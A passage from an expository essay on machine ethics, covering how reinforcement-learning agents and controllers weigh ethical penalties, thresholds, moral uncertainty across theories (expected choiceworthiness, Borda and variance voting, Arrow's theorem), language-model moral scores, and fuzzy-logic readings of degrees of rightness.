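The ethically best policy wins whenever *w* is above 4. A near tie on ethics requires a much larger weight. If a fourth policy scored 9 on the task and 0.999 on ethics, *w* would have to exceed 6,000.

Even an enormous weight doesn't rank the normative reward above the evaluative one. A policy that breaks a rule (−1) and performs three praiseworthy actions (+3) has an ethical reward of 2, which beats the helpful policy in the table. To prevent good deeds from ever outweighing a breach, a designer has to make the penalty larger than all the praise an agent could receive, or rank the two rewards separately.

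The embedding also requires ethical rewards that are already specified. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) addresses how to specify them. In its approach, a program that reasons about obligations detects when an agent breaks a norm and punishes the agent. These punishments shape the agent's behaviour whatever their size.

Like Tappolet, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) hold in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that good and bad come in degrees but right and wrong do not. A reward can therefore measure how good or bad an action is in some respect, while the action is right if it belongs to the best policy. On this view, a normative penalty of 10 does not make an action ten times as wrong as a penalty of 1. They also argue that reasons such as promises and harms differ in kind, so these reasons should not be treated merely as numbers that can always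 be added up.

### A one-in-a-billion risk

Strict (lexical) rankings cause problems when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a drone has to make an emergency landing, and its first priority is to minimise the risk of hitting a person. Landing at one site has a one in a billion risk of hitting someone and would cause no other damage. Landing at the other has no risk of hitting anyone but is certain to cut the power to 10,000 homes. A lexical ranking selects the second site, and would do so even if the landing cut the power to ten million homes.

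The lower criteria also lose nearly all their influence. If a program estimates risks to many decimal places, two options will almost never have exactly the same risk. A difference between 0.00200000 and 0.00200001 settles the choice, so the program never considers the power supply. Dennis and colleagues avoid this by recording only whether a plan risks violating a concern, but their aircraft then can't distinguish a one-in-a-billion risk of hitting someone from a near-certain one.

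Designers usually fix this with a threshold. The drone might treat any risk below one in a million as acceptable and choose the acceptable site that would cause the least damage. It would then choose the first site and leave the power on. Bremner and colleagues' robot used a threshold of this kind for the distance between a human and the danger.

### Either side of a threshold

Now suppose the risk is 1.1 in a million at the first site and 0.9 in a million at the second. The drone cuts off power to 10,000 homes to reduce the risk by 0.2 in a million. If both risks were 0.2 in a million lower, it would leave the power on, even though the difference between the sites would be the same.

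Small risks also accumulate. A landing with a risk of 0.9 in a million is acceptable every time, but over a million such landings the chance of hitting at least one person is about 59 percent. A threshold for single decisions therefore has to reflect how often the machine will make them.

Another version of the repair treats two risks as tied if they differ by less than one in a million. This can make the preferences circular:

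| Site | Risk per million landings | Homes without power |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10,000 |
| B | 0.6 | 5,000 |
| C | 1.2 | 0 |

B beats A because their risks count as tied and B cuts off fewer homes. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because C's risk is higher by more than one in a million. The drone's choice could then depend on the order in which it compares the sites.

*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) tested a threshold in Craftax, a survival game. In one dilemma, the agent can easily get food by killing harmless animals, but it could farm instead. Without ethical training, the agent killed at least one animal in 95 percent of episodes. The researchers compared three ways to restrain it: a fixed penalty weight, a limit on the average number of killings, and a threshold of one killing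 that applied to each episode separately.

| Method | Average points | Episodes with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in each episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Limit on the average | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed weight | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

A limit on the average lets good episodes offset bad ones. An agent that kills ten animals in one episode and none in the next nine still averages one per episode. The threshold prevents this, and the agent lost no more points under it than under the limit.

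The fixed weight looks worst partly because that agent killed more often overall, which helps explain both its extra points and its bad episodes. The limit on the average is a fairer comparison, and the advantage over it is small. The advantage was larger in a second dilemma about cutting down too many trees, where 10 percent of episodes went over the threshold compared with 55 percent, although one training run in that dilemma collapsed.

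The threshold agent still killed an animal in about half of its episodes. The formula behind it shows why:

utility = *g* × points − killings, where *g* = 1 / (1 + e^(−12(1.5 − killings)))

The factor *g* acts as a gate. It is almost 1 for up to one killing and almost 0 for two or more. For an episode with 35 points, the utility is:

| Killings | Gate | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 35.0 |
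| 1 | 0.998 | 33.9 |
| 2 | 0.002 | −1.9 |
| 3 | 0.000 | −3.0 |

The first killing lowers utility by about 1 point, the second by about 36 and the third by about 1 again. Singh and colleagues estimate that a killing earns the agent about 2.5 game points, so the first one is worthwhile for it. Yet the second animal's death is no worse than the first's. With a threshold of zero, the agent almost never killed anything, and its average score fell to 30.9 points.

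A designer could make the gate close more gradually. Replacing the 12 in the formula with 1 spreads the penalty much more evenly, at roughly 8 to 10 points for each of the first three killings. But large gains can then offset more killings. To beat a 35-point episode with no killings, an episode with two killings would need about 15,000 points with the steep gate but only 85 with the gradual one.

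## Whether scores from different moral theories share a scale

Asking how many game points could offset a killing presupposes a scale that measures both. Any controller that adds two moral scores, averages them or uses the lower one likewise requires its evaluators to score on a shared scale.

Suppose action A scores 6 for right and 4 for good, and action B scores 3 for right and 8 for good. Adding the scores favours B, by 11 to 10. A more cautious controller judges each action by its lower score and favours A, by 4 to 3. Now double every right score, or leave those alone and halve every good score:

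| Scales | A (right, good) | B (right, good) | Sum picks | Minimum picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6, 4 | 3, 8 | B (11 to 10) | A (4 to 3) |
| Right doubled | 12, 4 | 6, 8 | A (16 to 14) | B (6 to 4) |
| Good halved | 6, 2 | 3, 4 | A (8 to 7) | B (3 to 2) |

Either change reverses both decisions, though it alters only how many units of good one unit of right is worth. A still scores twice as high as B for right, and B twice as high as A for good.

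Multiplying the scores makes the ranking independent of each scale's unit, but not of its zero point. Both actions then score 24, and doubling either scale leaves them tied. But if every right score goes up by 1, B wins by 32 to 28, and if every right score goes down by 1, A wins by 20 to 16. A lexical order depends on neither the unit nor the zero point, because it never compares a right score with a good one.

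Giving both evaluators a range from 1 to 10 doesn't create a common unit. A large dog and a large house can both score 9 out of 10 for size, even though the house is much bigger.

### What a theory leaves open

Temperature has the same freedom. Celsius and Fahrenheit use different units and different zero points, but they agree about which of two days is warmer and about whether one rise in temperature is twice another. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, apply this to choiceworthiness, the strength of the reasons a theory gives for an action. If a theory measures choiceworthiness on an interval scale, as Celsius measures temperature, then any new scores of the following form represent it equally well:

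new score = *k* × old score + *c*, where *k* is greater than 0

A theory's verdicts on gambles can show that it has an interval scale. Suppose a utilitarian thinks that saving one person for certain is as good as a 50 percent chance of saving two others. The step from saving nobody to saving one is then the same size as the step from saving one to saving two. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 fit this, and so do 0, 10 and 20. Doubling the scores for right in the opening example also preserves the relative sizes of the steps, so if the theory of right has an interval scale, it gives no reason to prefer scores of 6 and 3 to 12 and 6.

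Some theories fix only the order of the scores. In Kant's ethics, as MacAskill and his co-authors read it, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask which of the two gaps is larger. Squaring the right scores to 36 and 9 would therefore be as faithful as doubling them.

MacAskill and colleagues show that matching two theories at a point where they agree fails to give them a common scale, because the conversion rate depends on whose life the designer uses for the match. Utilitarians count every extra year of good life equally, while prioritarians give more weight to benefits for people who have had less. Both think that saving two similar people is twice as good as saving one, so one life saved could serve as the common unit. Suppose a drug gives someone nine more years, and the prioritarian values a life at the square root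 of its length. For a 16-year-old, the gain is √25 − √16 = 1 prioritarian unit, so that unit equals nine utilitarian ones. For a 64-year-old, the gain is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian ones.

### Unsure which theory is true, or sure that several things count

A designer who is unsure which theory is true can give each one a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The credences add up to 1 because at most one of the rival theories is true. A pluralist such as W. D. Ross combines considerations because he thinks promises and welfare both count, so the pluralist's weights describe how important each consideration is.

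Suppose a care robot can prevent a fall only by breaking a promise to a patient. A designer with 60 percent credence in utilitarianism and 40 percent in a theory of duty thinks the promise may have had no weight of its own, while a pluralist is certain that it had some, and may want the robot to apologise even though breaking the promise was right. A good argument for utilitarianism raises the designer's credence in it and so lowers their credence in the theory of duty, but a pluralist who decides that welfare matters more than they had thought needn't care any less about promises.

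Narayanan's rule that an action should be both right and good is closer to pluralism, as is METHAD's map of medical principles. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) draws a similar distinction in machine learning. Methods for learning with several objectives search for the set of efficient trade-offs between them but do not determine which one an agent should adopt. Assigning credences to the objectives also implies that one of them may be the true one.

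Designers need an exchange rate between scores whether they combine considerations within one pluralist theory or combine rival theories. A pluralist can defend a rate as part of their moral view, by arguing about how serious an injury has to be before it justifies breaking a promise. A designer combining rival theories can't defend one this way, because a utilitarian and a Kantian can each state their whole theory without saying how its units convert into the other's.

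### Weighing theories by their credence

The most direct way to handle moral uncertainty is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means multiplying each theory's score for an action by the credence in that theory and adding up the results:

expected choiceworthiness of *a* = C₁ × W₁(*a*) + C₂ × W₂(*a*) + …

Here C₁ is the credence in theory 1, and W₁(*a*) is the choiceworthiness of action *a* according to it. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the appeal with a doctor, Susan, who has three options and is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. In this version, the numbers are invented:

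| Option | If it does not matter | If it does | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Permissible (0) | Extremely wrong (−100) | −50 |
| B | Slightly wrong (−1) | Slightly wrong (−1) | −1 |
| C | Extremely wrong (−100) | Permissible (0) | −50 |

B is the sensible choice even though Susan is certain that it is wrong, so any method that picks the action most likely to be right will not choose B.

The main argument for the formula is that people already reason this way about facts. Someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit of π should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that wins a dollar if the digit is 7, even though the digit could not have been different, just as moral truths are usually thought to be necessary. People may also not know whether their uncertainty is factual or moral. Someone who wonders whether a chicken is a person in the moral sense may be unsure what the chicken experiences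 or which experiences matter. It would be odd if the right way to decide whether to eat the chicken depended on which of these they were unsure about.

The main objection is that the formula needs an exchange rate between theories. MacAskill and colleagues reply that theories can sometimes be compared, and they use the formula only in those cases. Judgements about examples can at least put bounds on the rate. Peter Singer argues that failing to donate to people in extreme poverty is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be wrong to refuse to spend $3,200 on a one-in-ten chance of saving a drowning child, but they are much less sure about a one-in-a-hundred chance. They infer that not giving if Singer is right is at least ten times, and perhaps less than a hundred times, as bad as giving if he is wrong. On that estimate, someone with at least 10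 percent credence in Singer's view should give, and someone with less than 1 percent may keep the money.

This is progress, but a tenfold range is wide for a controller, because a factor of two reversed both decisions in the opening example.

Another reply is that all moral theories use one universal scale of value. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, objects that if there is such a scale, there are also many versions of utilitarianism, some of which attach twice as much value to everything as others. The usual arguments for utilitarianism give no reason to believe one version over another, so the arbitrary choice of an exchange rate between theories becomes an arbitrary choice of credences in these versions.

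### Following the most credible theory

A designer can avoid converting scores between theories by following whichever theory has the highest credence. Gustafsson and Torpman (2014), in *In defence of my favourite theory*, argued that this rule gives consistent choices over time. They also argued that its main rivals either need comparisons between theories or lead to a moral version of a money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone worse off.

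Critics object that the method ignores the stakes. If a choice is trivial under a theory with 51 percent credence but grave under one with 49 percent, following the first theory seems reckless. Defenders reply that "trivial" and "grave" here compare stakes across the two theories, so the objection assumes a shared scale, which the method does not use.

Deciding what counts as one theory is harder. Suppose someone has 60 percent credence in utilitarianism and 40 percent in a theory that forbids killing one person to save ten. The method follows the theory with the highest credence, so it recommends the killing. If the person then notices that their credence in utilitarianism is split between two slightly different versions, with 30 percent in each, the method forbids the killing. Gustafsson and Torpman would count two versions as one theory only if the person is certain never to face a choice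 on which they differ. MacAskill and colleagues respond with the example of a person who has 2 percent credence in utilitarianism and 1 percent in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism. All 98 recommend the same action, but the method follows utilitarianism. Gustafsson replies that if the 98 obviously belong together, there must be a sensible way to group theories, and the method could use it.

Gustafsson has since rejected the method for another reason. A machine might assign equal probability to two theories and be about to receive evidence that will raise one of them to 60 percent. It would then choose between a bold action, worth 5 on the favoured theory and 1 on the other, and a cautious action, worth 4 on both. If it follows the favoured theory, it will take the bold action whichever theory that is.

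If theory 1 is true, there is a 60 percent chance that the evidence will favour it, so the policy of acting boldly has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while acting cautiously is worth 4. The figures are the same if theory 2 is true. The bold policy is therefore worse whichever theory is true. This conclusion doesn't require comparing scores between theories, because each calculation uses only one theory's scores.

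The argument also applies to methods that rescale the scores for each decision, such as by setting each theory's best available action to 1 and its worst to 0. In the example, these methods also choose boldly. A controller with a fixed exchange rate avoids the problem, even if the rate is arbitrary. Gustafsson concludes that maximising expected value may still be the best approach to moral uncertainty, unless it is irrational to be unsure between theories. For a machine, that is a reason to use one fixed rate, although it doesn't help in choosing that rate.

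### Treating theories as voters

Moral theories that only rank actions can be combined by voting, much as elections reach decisions even though voters' preferences are hard to put on one scale. MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule for this case. Each theory gives an action one point for every action it ranks lower, and the controller weights those points by its credence in the theory.

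Their example is a judge who is confident that a murder suspect is innocent, while a crowd outside will riot, killing several people, if the court acquits him. The judge can convict, order a retrial or acquit:

| Theory | Credence | Convict | Retrial | Acquit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 35% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Common-sense | 34% | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Deontological | 31% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Weighted total | | 0.70 | 1.34 | 0.96 |

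Following the most credible theory would mean convicting an innocent man. The Borda rule selects a retrial, which ranks first or second under every theory.

However, the rule treats every step in a ranking as equally large, and extra options can change the result. Suppose a car can take control or leave the driver in control, and theories with 65 percent of the credence favour taking control, which wins by 0.65 to 0.35. Now suppose the car has a third option, leaving the driver in control with a warning light switched off, which every theory ranks just below doing so with the light on. Taking control scores 0.65 × 2 = 1.30, and leaving the driver in control with the light on scores 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 = 1.35. The car now leaves the driver in control because of an added option that no theory ranks first.

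MacAskill and colleagues reply by giving the options weights, so that splitting one option in two also splits its weight. An action's score is then the total weight of the options ranked below it minus the total weight of those ranked above it. If taking control has a weight of one half and each version of leaving the driver alone has a quarter, taking control wins again, by 0.15 to 0.10. But somebody has to set the weights, and Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, doubts that any natural weighting would keep irrelevant facts about the situation from affecting the result. He prefers a method based on head-to-head comparisons. MacAskill and colleagues object to such methods because greater credence in a theory can lead to a worse outcome by that theory's own ranking. In one of their cases, raising a theory's credence from 1/16 to 1/4 replaces the winner with an option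 that the theory ranks lower.

When theories do measure how much better one action is than another, ranking discards that information. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best available action as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad. In the opening example, A then scores 1 for right and 0 for good, B scores 0 and 1, and they tie if the theories have equal credence. Rescaling the original numbers doesn't change this result. A compromise action with 5 for right and 7 for good would score 0.67 and 0.75, beating both.

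Lockhart's method gives too much influence to theories that sort actions into two classes. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with 99 percent credence in a utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1 percent in a theory that forbids all lying. If the method equalises the theories' best and worst actions across all possible situations, a lie counts as being as bad as causing those ten billion lives of agony. Under the method, the person must not lie to a murderer to save their family, even if their credence in the theory that forbids lying is far below 1 percent.

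MacAskill and colleagues divide each theory's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. They call this variance voting and argue that it gives equally credible theories equal influence. A theory that rates all actions the same has no influence on a decision, and the standard deviation measures how far a theory's scores are from that case.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, replace the single vote with an imagined parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. They prefer proportional chances voting, which gives an option with 30 percent of the votes a 30 percent chance of winning. If a car used this method to decide whether to swerve, the decision could depend on chance, which would be hard to explain to the people it hit.

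### Arrow's theorem

Head-to-head votes between theories can form a cycle. Suppose a manager is choosing among three applicants and has 30 percent credence in a theory that ranks them A, B, C, 30 percent in one that ranks them B, C, A, and 40 percent in one that ranks them C, A, B. Weighted by credence, A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 70 to 30.

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty is general. If there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, but at least two, no method of turning the voters' rankings into an overall ranking satisfies all of these conditions:

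- It works for every possible combination of rankings and always gives a complete ranking without circles.
- If every voter ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders A and B, and not on other options.
- There is no dictator, a voter whose preferences always prevail.

The theorem applies to a machine that treats theories as voters, uses only their rankings, has three or more actions and may face any combination of rankings. It still applies when the theories have fixed credences, because weighting three theories at 35, 34 and 31 percent is still a way of turning three rankings into one. Following the most credible theory violates only the last condition, because it makes that theory a dictator. The Borda rule violates the third condition, as in the warning light example.

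The theorem does not apply to Narayanan's combining controller because the controller only decides whether to take over. With two options, a simple majority vote among three equally credible theories meets all the conditions. Limiting the possible rankings can also help. If a car can leave the driver alone, sound a warning or take over, and no theory ever ranks the warning last, head-to-head votes cannot form a cycle.

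The theorem does not apply to comparable scores because they contain more information than rankings. If the units of right and good are equal, B beats A by 11 to 10 whatever other actions are available to the car, because the comparison uses only the scores of A and B. Adding the scores also preserves any preference that all the theories share, and no single theory always determines the ranking.

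Numerical scores alone do not avoid the theorem. If each theory's scores can be rescaled freely, scores of 6 and 3 for A and B could just as well be 100 and 0, or 3.1 and 3. When a comparison of A and B may use only their own scores, the only usable information is the order in which each theory ranks them, so the theorem still applies.

### Voting inside a learning agent

Ecoffet and Lehman reported an early test of these ideas in reinforcement learning in a 2021 conference paper. Each theory has its own reward function and a fixed credence. Adding the credence-weighted rewards would favour whichever theory had the larger reward values, so the researchers looked for methods in which a theory's influence depends only on its credence.

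In Nash voting, each theory is represented by a learned program, and all the programs start with the same budget of votes. At every step, the programs spend votes for or against each action, and the action with the highest credence-weighted total wins. The researchers tested this in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, where a trolley is heading for several people and the agent can divert it towards one bystander. When there was only one decision, saving votes had no benefit, so the theory with the higher credence won however many people were on the track. When the agent faced two such decisions on one budget, without knowing how many lives the second would involve, the programs learned to save votes if little was at stake in the first.

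Nash voting also failed to find compromises. In another grid world, the agent could push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing. Diverting almost never won, even though it was second best for the deontological theory and, when more than two people were on the main track, for the utilitarian one.

Variance voting did find the compromise. The agent chooses the action with the highest total of

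C × (Q − μ) / σ

over all theories, where C is the theory's credence, Q the value it expects from the action, μ its average over the available actions, and σ its standard deviation. With ten people on the main track, equal credences and a standard deviation taken over this one choice, the published values give:

| Action | Utilitarian value | Deontological value | Utilitarian, normalised | Deontological, normalised | Total |
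|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | 0.83 | −1.37 | −0.27 |
| Divert the trolley | −2 | −1 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −1.41 | 0.98 | −0.21 |

The weakness of variance voting appeared when Ecoffet and Lehman gave the agent a "doomsday" action that harms a huge number of people, worth −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the deontological one. Both theories rank it last, but adding it made the agent do nothing in many cases where it would otherwise have diverted the trolley. Under the variance voting formula, with five people on the track and no doomsday action, the agent diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50 percent. Adding doomsday raises that threshold to about 89 percent, because it stretches the utilitarian scale so much that the difference between one victim and five nearly vanishes. Ecoffet and Lehman point out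 that a program could detect and delete doomsday because of its ranking, but they don't see how to generalise this to subtler cases.

Their program averages each theory's variance over all the situations the agent encounters, so the exchange rate between theories can stay the same from one choice to the next. This makes the agent sensitive to stakes, and a fixed rate also avoids Gustafsson's problem. But the rate then depends on the agent's experience. A car trained mainly on motorways and one trained mainly outside schools could trade duty against welfare differently, despite having the same theories and credences.

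Ecoffet and Lehman wrote the moral values by hand for grid worlds far simpler than a road. As an alternative, they suggest asking human experts what an agent should do when it is unsure between theories, and inferring a common scale from the answers.

### Scores from language models

Language models can now supply moral assessments that designers used to write by hand. In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) add an ethical layer to an agent already trained on its task by reinforcement learning. They then fine-tune the agent with feedback from a language model instead of humans. The layer is meant to work for any task, so that designers don't have to write a new ethical reward for each one.

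A designer might ask a language model to rate an action from 0 to 1, first as a utilitarian and then as a Kantian. The shared range does not make the ratings comparable, for the same reason as with the dog and the house. The model may still have learned something from human writing about how serious a lie is compared with an injury. To test this, the designer could ask it how many minor injuries a lie would have to prevent to be justified, then check whether the answers fit the ratings and stay the same when the question is reworded. Answers that passed both checks would be evidence of a scale that people share, much like the experts' answers that Ecoffet and Lehman had in mind.

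Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, merge scores from several language models instead of several theories. Each model rates how acceptable an action is, and more reliable models get more weight. Because all the models answer the same question, their scores are easier to compare than scores for duty and scores for consequences. When a model strays too far from the consensus, the researchers adjust its internal representations of words for moral theories until its judgements move closer. This makes the group more consistent, but it would also remove the disagreement when the outlier was right.

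*MoralReason* (2025) avoids merging moral frameworks by training language models to apply a particular one (utilitarian, deontological or virtue-based) to unfamiliar situations. Its data set has 680 ambiguous scenarios with separate reasoning for each framework.

*MET* (2026) lets the language model choose the method. The model receives a description of a situation and must select criteria for judging it. For moral uncertainty, the options include committing to the most defensible framework, comparing several without reducing them to one metric, choosing the most probable answer, maximising expected value, and choosing the least harmful outcome. The model could therefore add the scores in one case and go by the worst score in the next, picking B and then A from the same numbers.

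## Whether a fuzzy score can represent an ethical theory

A fair way to convert between two moral scores would not establish what each score measures. In Narayanan's high-risk case, the rule for taking control fires at 1, the evaluator's score is 7.71, and the combining controller's support is 0.87. Narayanan does not specify which of these numbers measures how right it is to take control.

### Readings of "right to degree 0.6"

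A score of 0.6 could mean that the action is a borderline case of "right", as a man of 180 cm is a borderline case of "tall". Dyoub and Lisi call morality fuzzy because it lacks clear boundaries and varies with context, culture and individual perspective. Only the lack of clear boundaries is vagueness in this sense. If 60 percent of people approve of an action, the figure measures agreement, and each person may have a definite view. A moral conflict need not be a borderline case either. Missing a lunch appointment to help someone injured in a crash is clearly right, although it breaks a promise.

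The number could also be the probability that the action is right. But as Elkan (1994) points out in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*, the probabilities of two claims only set limits on the probability that both are true. If taking control has a 60 percent chance of being right and a 70 percent chance of being good, the chance that it is both is somewhere between 30 and 60 percent. The fuzzy minimum always gives the top of the range, here 60 percent, which is correct only if taking control is certain to be good whenever it is right.

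A third possibility is that 0.6 measures the strength of the reasons for an action. Reasons for the same action usually reinforce each other, but taking the minimum does not reflect this. In Elkan's example, the evidence that a melon is red inside has a strength of 0.5, and the evidence that it is green outside has a strength of 0.8. In fuzzy logic, the evidence that it is a watermelon then has a strength of 0.5, although the two signs together are stronger evidence than that. Similarly, there is more reason for a car to brake if braking protects both a cyclist and a child than if only one of them is there.

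### How serious a wrong is

The score might instead measure how serious a wrong would be. Hurka (2019), in *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*, accepts that an act is either wrong or not, but argues that some wrongs are more serious than others. A murderer deserves more blame and should feel more guilt than someone who breaks a promise to have lunch. Hurka compares this to height. A person is either over six feet tall or not, but someone who is six feet ten is over by much more than someone who is six feet one.

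Many wrong acts also fulfil a duty. The seriousness of such an act can be measured by the strength of the duty it breaks, either alone or minus the strength of the duty it fulfils. Suppose one act breaks a duty of strength 10 and fulfils one of strength 6, while another breaks a duty of strength 6 and fulfils one of strength 1. The first act is more serious if only broken duties count (10 against 6), but the second is more serious after subtraction (5 against 4).

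Hurka favours subtraction for duties to do good. If someone ought to save ten people from drowning but saves only six because a TV show is about to start, those six lives make the wrong less serious. But if a doctor kills a homeless person and uses the organs to save five patients, Hurka doubts that the five lives make the killing much less serious. Ignoring the lives saved also seems mistaken, because killing one person to save nineteen would then be as bad as killing one to save nobody. Hurka therefore suggests a mixture of the two measures for duties such as the one against killing.

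Suppose killing an innocent person is permitted only if it saves at least twenty others. Measured in lives, and with equal weight for both measures, the mixture gives these results:

| Lives saved by killing one person | Broken duty only | After subtraction | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 20 | 15 | 17.5 |
| 19 | 20 | 1 | 10.5 |
| 20 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

Under subtraction, the wrong shrinks gradually as the number of lives saved approaches twenty, like a fuzzy curve for "wrong" that slopes down to zero. Under the mixture, saving one more life turns a wrong of 10.5 into a permissible act. A fuzzy curve can include sudden drops like this, but designers usually choose fuzzy logic to avoid them. Hurka admits that others may not share the intuitions behind the mixture and that using subtraction throughout is defensible. A designer who draws a smooth curve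 for the duty not to kill has chosen subtraction over the mixture.

Degrees of rightness are less useful than degrees of wrongness. Hurka thinks that saving ten lives is more importantly right than keeping a minor promise, but this compares acts from different situations. Within a single choice, all the right acts have equally strong support, because an act with weaker support than another would not be right. If a controller rates braking 0.9 for rightness and swerving 0.7, the difference could show at most how far swerving falls short of being right.

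### Which theories allow degrees

Hurka's measures only work if whatever makes acts wrong comes in degrees. It does in W. D. Ross's theory, where duties have different strengths and can outweigh one another. But Kant's tests for wrongness, on a straightforward reading, are all-or-nothing. One forbids acting on a maxim, the principle behind an action, if a world in which everyone acts on it would be self-contradictory, and a contradiction can't be partial. Another forbids treating people merely as means, and a person who treats someone even slightly as an end does not treat them merely as a means.

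A lying promise to have lunch is as seriously wrong as murder by these tests, and Hurka considers this an objection to Kant's view. Someone who accepts the tests could read a Kantian score of 0.6 as the probability that an action passes them, but not as the degree to which it passes.

Rules with built-in exceptions can differ in strength. For example, the rule "do not kill unless this saves at least twenty lives" can be stronger than the rule "keep your promises". But a doctor who kills one person to save two breaks the first rule just as much as a doctor who kills one to save five.

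Consequentialism looks more suitable for scoring, since goodness comes in degrees. Norcross (2006), in *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, argues that utilitarians should stop drawing a line between right and wrong. Suppose Smith and Jones are each required to give $10,000 to charity. Smith is wavering between $9,000 and $10,000, and Jones between $7,999 and $9,000. Persuading Smith to give the larger amount would turn a wrong act into a right one, while Jones would act wrongly either way. But persuading Jones would raise one dollar more, so a utilitarian has no reason to think persuading Smith is more important. Norcross concludes that utilitarians should judge only how much better one act is than another, and that duty is not part of fundamental morality.

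In *Scalar Consequentialism the Right Way*, Sinhababu (2018) keeps the words "right" and "wrong" but treats them as matters of degree. A consequentialist can also keep a strict line between right and wrong and measure how far an act falls below it. In *Consequentialism with Wrongness Depending on the Difficulty of Doing Better*, Gustafsson (2016) considers three acts worth 100, 99 and 0. It seems reasonable to call the third more wrong than the second, since it falls 100 units short of the best act and the second only 1. This measure depends on what else the agent can do. If a fourth act worth 1,000 becomes available, the first act falls 900 units short, although its own effects are the same.

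The philosopher Martin Peterson holds that rightness comes in degrees when moral considerations conflict. On his view, if one policy produces the most wellbeing and another distributes it most equally, each is partly right. Many people talk this way, calling a well-meant lie a bit right and a bit wrong. Tanyi and a co-author reply that a theory can keep every consideration visible in its analysis and still judge the act entirely right or entirely wrong overall. A controller built this way would store the separate scores for inspection but return a definite verdict.

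| View | What comes in degrees |
|---|---|
| Kant's tests, on Hurka's reading | Nothing |
| Rules with built-in exceptions | The strength of each rule |
| Ross's duties | The strength of duties and the seriousness of wrongs |
| Classic utilitarianism | Goodness, and how far an act falls short of the best |
| Norcross's utilitarianism | Goodness, with no line between right and wrong |
| Sinhababu's consequentialism | Rightness and wrongness |
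| Peterson's consequentialism | Rightness and wrongness, when considerations conflict |

### "Right and not right"

Degrees of truth cause a logical problem even for ethical theories that allow degrees. Fuzzy logic usually computes "not right" by subtracting the degree of "right" from 1, so an action that is right to degree 0.5 is also not right to degree 0.5. If "and" is computed by taking the lower of the two degrees, "right and not right" is true to degree 0.5, whereas in ordinary logic it is always false.

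Changing the formula for "and" does not solve the problem. Adding the degrees and subtracting 1 gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0 for "right and not right", which is correct. But it also gives 0 for "right and right", which means the same as "right" and should therefore be true to degree 0.5. The philosopher Kit Fine made the general point in 1975 with a blob whose colour is on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink and red" is false, while "the blob is pink and pink" is as borderline as "the blob is pink". Any formula that uses only the two degrees must give both conjunctions the same value. Some fuzzy logicians reply that contradictions are half true in borderline cases, and people do say that a man of average height "is and isn't tall".

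Elkan's best-known objection, first published in 1993, concerns sentences that ordinary logic treats as equivalent, such as these two:

- It is not the case that taking control is right but not good.
- Taking control is good, or it is neither right nor good.

Suppose taking control is right to degree 0.2 and good to degree 0.4. The sentence "Taking control is not both right and not good" is then true to degree 1 − min(0.2, 0.6) = 0.8. In classical logic it is equivalent to "Taking control is good, or it is neither right nor good", but that sentence is true to degree max(0.4, min(0.8, 0.6)) = 0.6. Elkan proved that if such pairs must always have the same degree, any two sentences must have either equal degrees or degrees that add up to 1. Since "2 + 2 = 4" is true to degree 1, every other sentence would have to be true to degree 1 or 0, and fuzzy logic would have only two values.

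The usual reply is to reject the requirement that fuzzy logic respect every equivalence of ordinary logic. A review of *Elkan's theoretical argument, reconsidered* (2001) calls Elkan's result almost obvious given that requirement. The paper, by Trillas and Alsina, shows that many fuzzy theories can keep the equivalence Elkan used, but only by giving up the De Morgan laws, one of which says that "not both" means the same as "at least one is not".

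### Objections that matter to a controller

A controller can work even if most of this remains unsettled. None of Narayanan's rules tests whether an action is both right and not right. On the right/wrong evaluator's output scale, a score of 7 counts as both fully right and fully wrong, because membership in "wrong" stays at 1 up to 7 and membership in "right" reaches 1 at that score. The car still gets a verdict because the combining controller applies its own curves to the score.

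Elkan's example could matter if a designer used one of the two sentences as a condition in a rule. The rule would fire at 0.8 with the first wording and at 0.6 with the second, although most readers would expect the same result from both. A programmer can find such differences by testing both versions. The differences are harder to accept in a machine that displays its rules as reasons, because people will interpret those reasons with ordinary logic.

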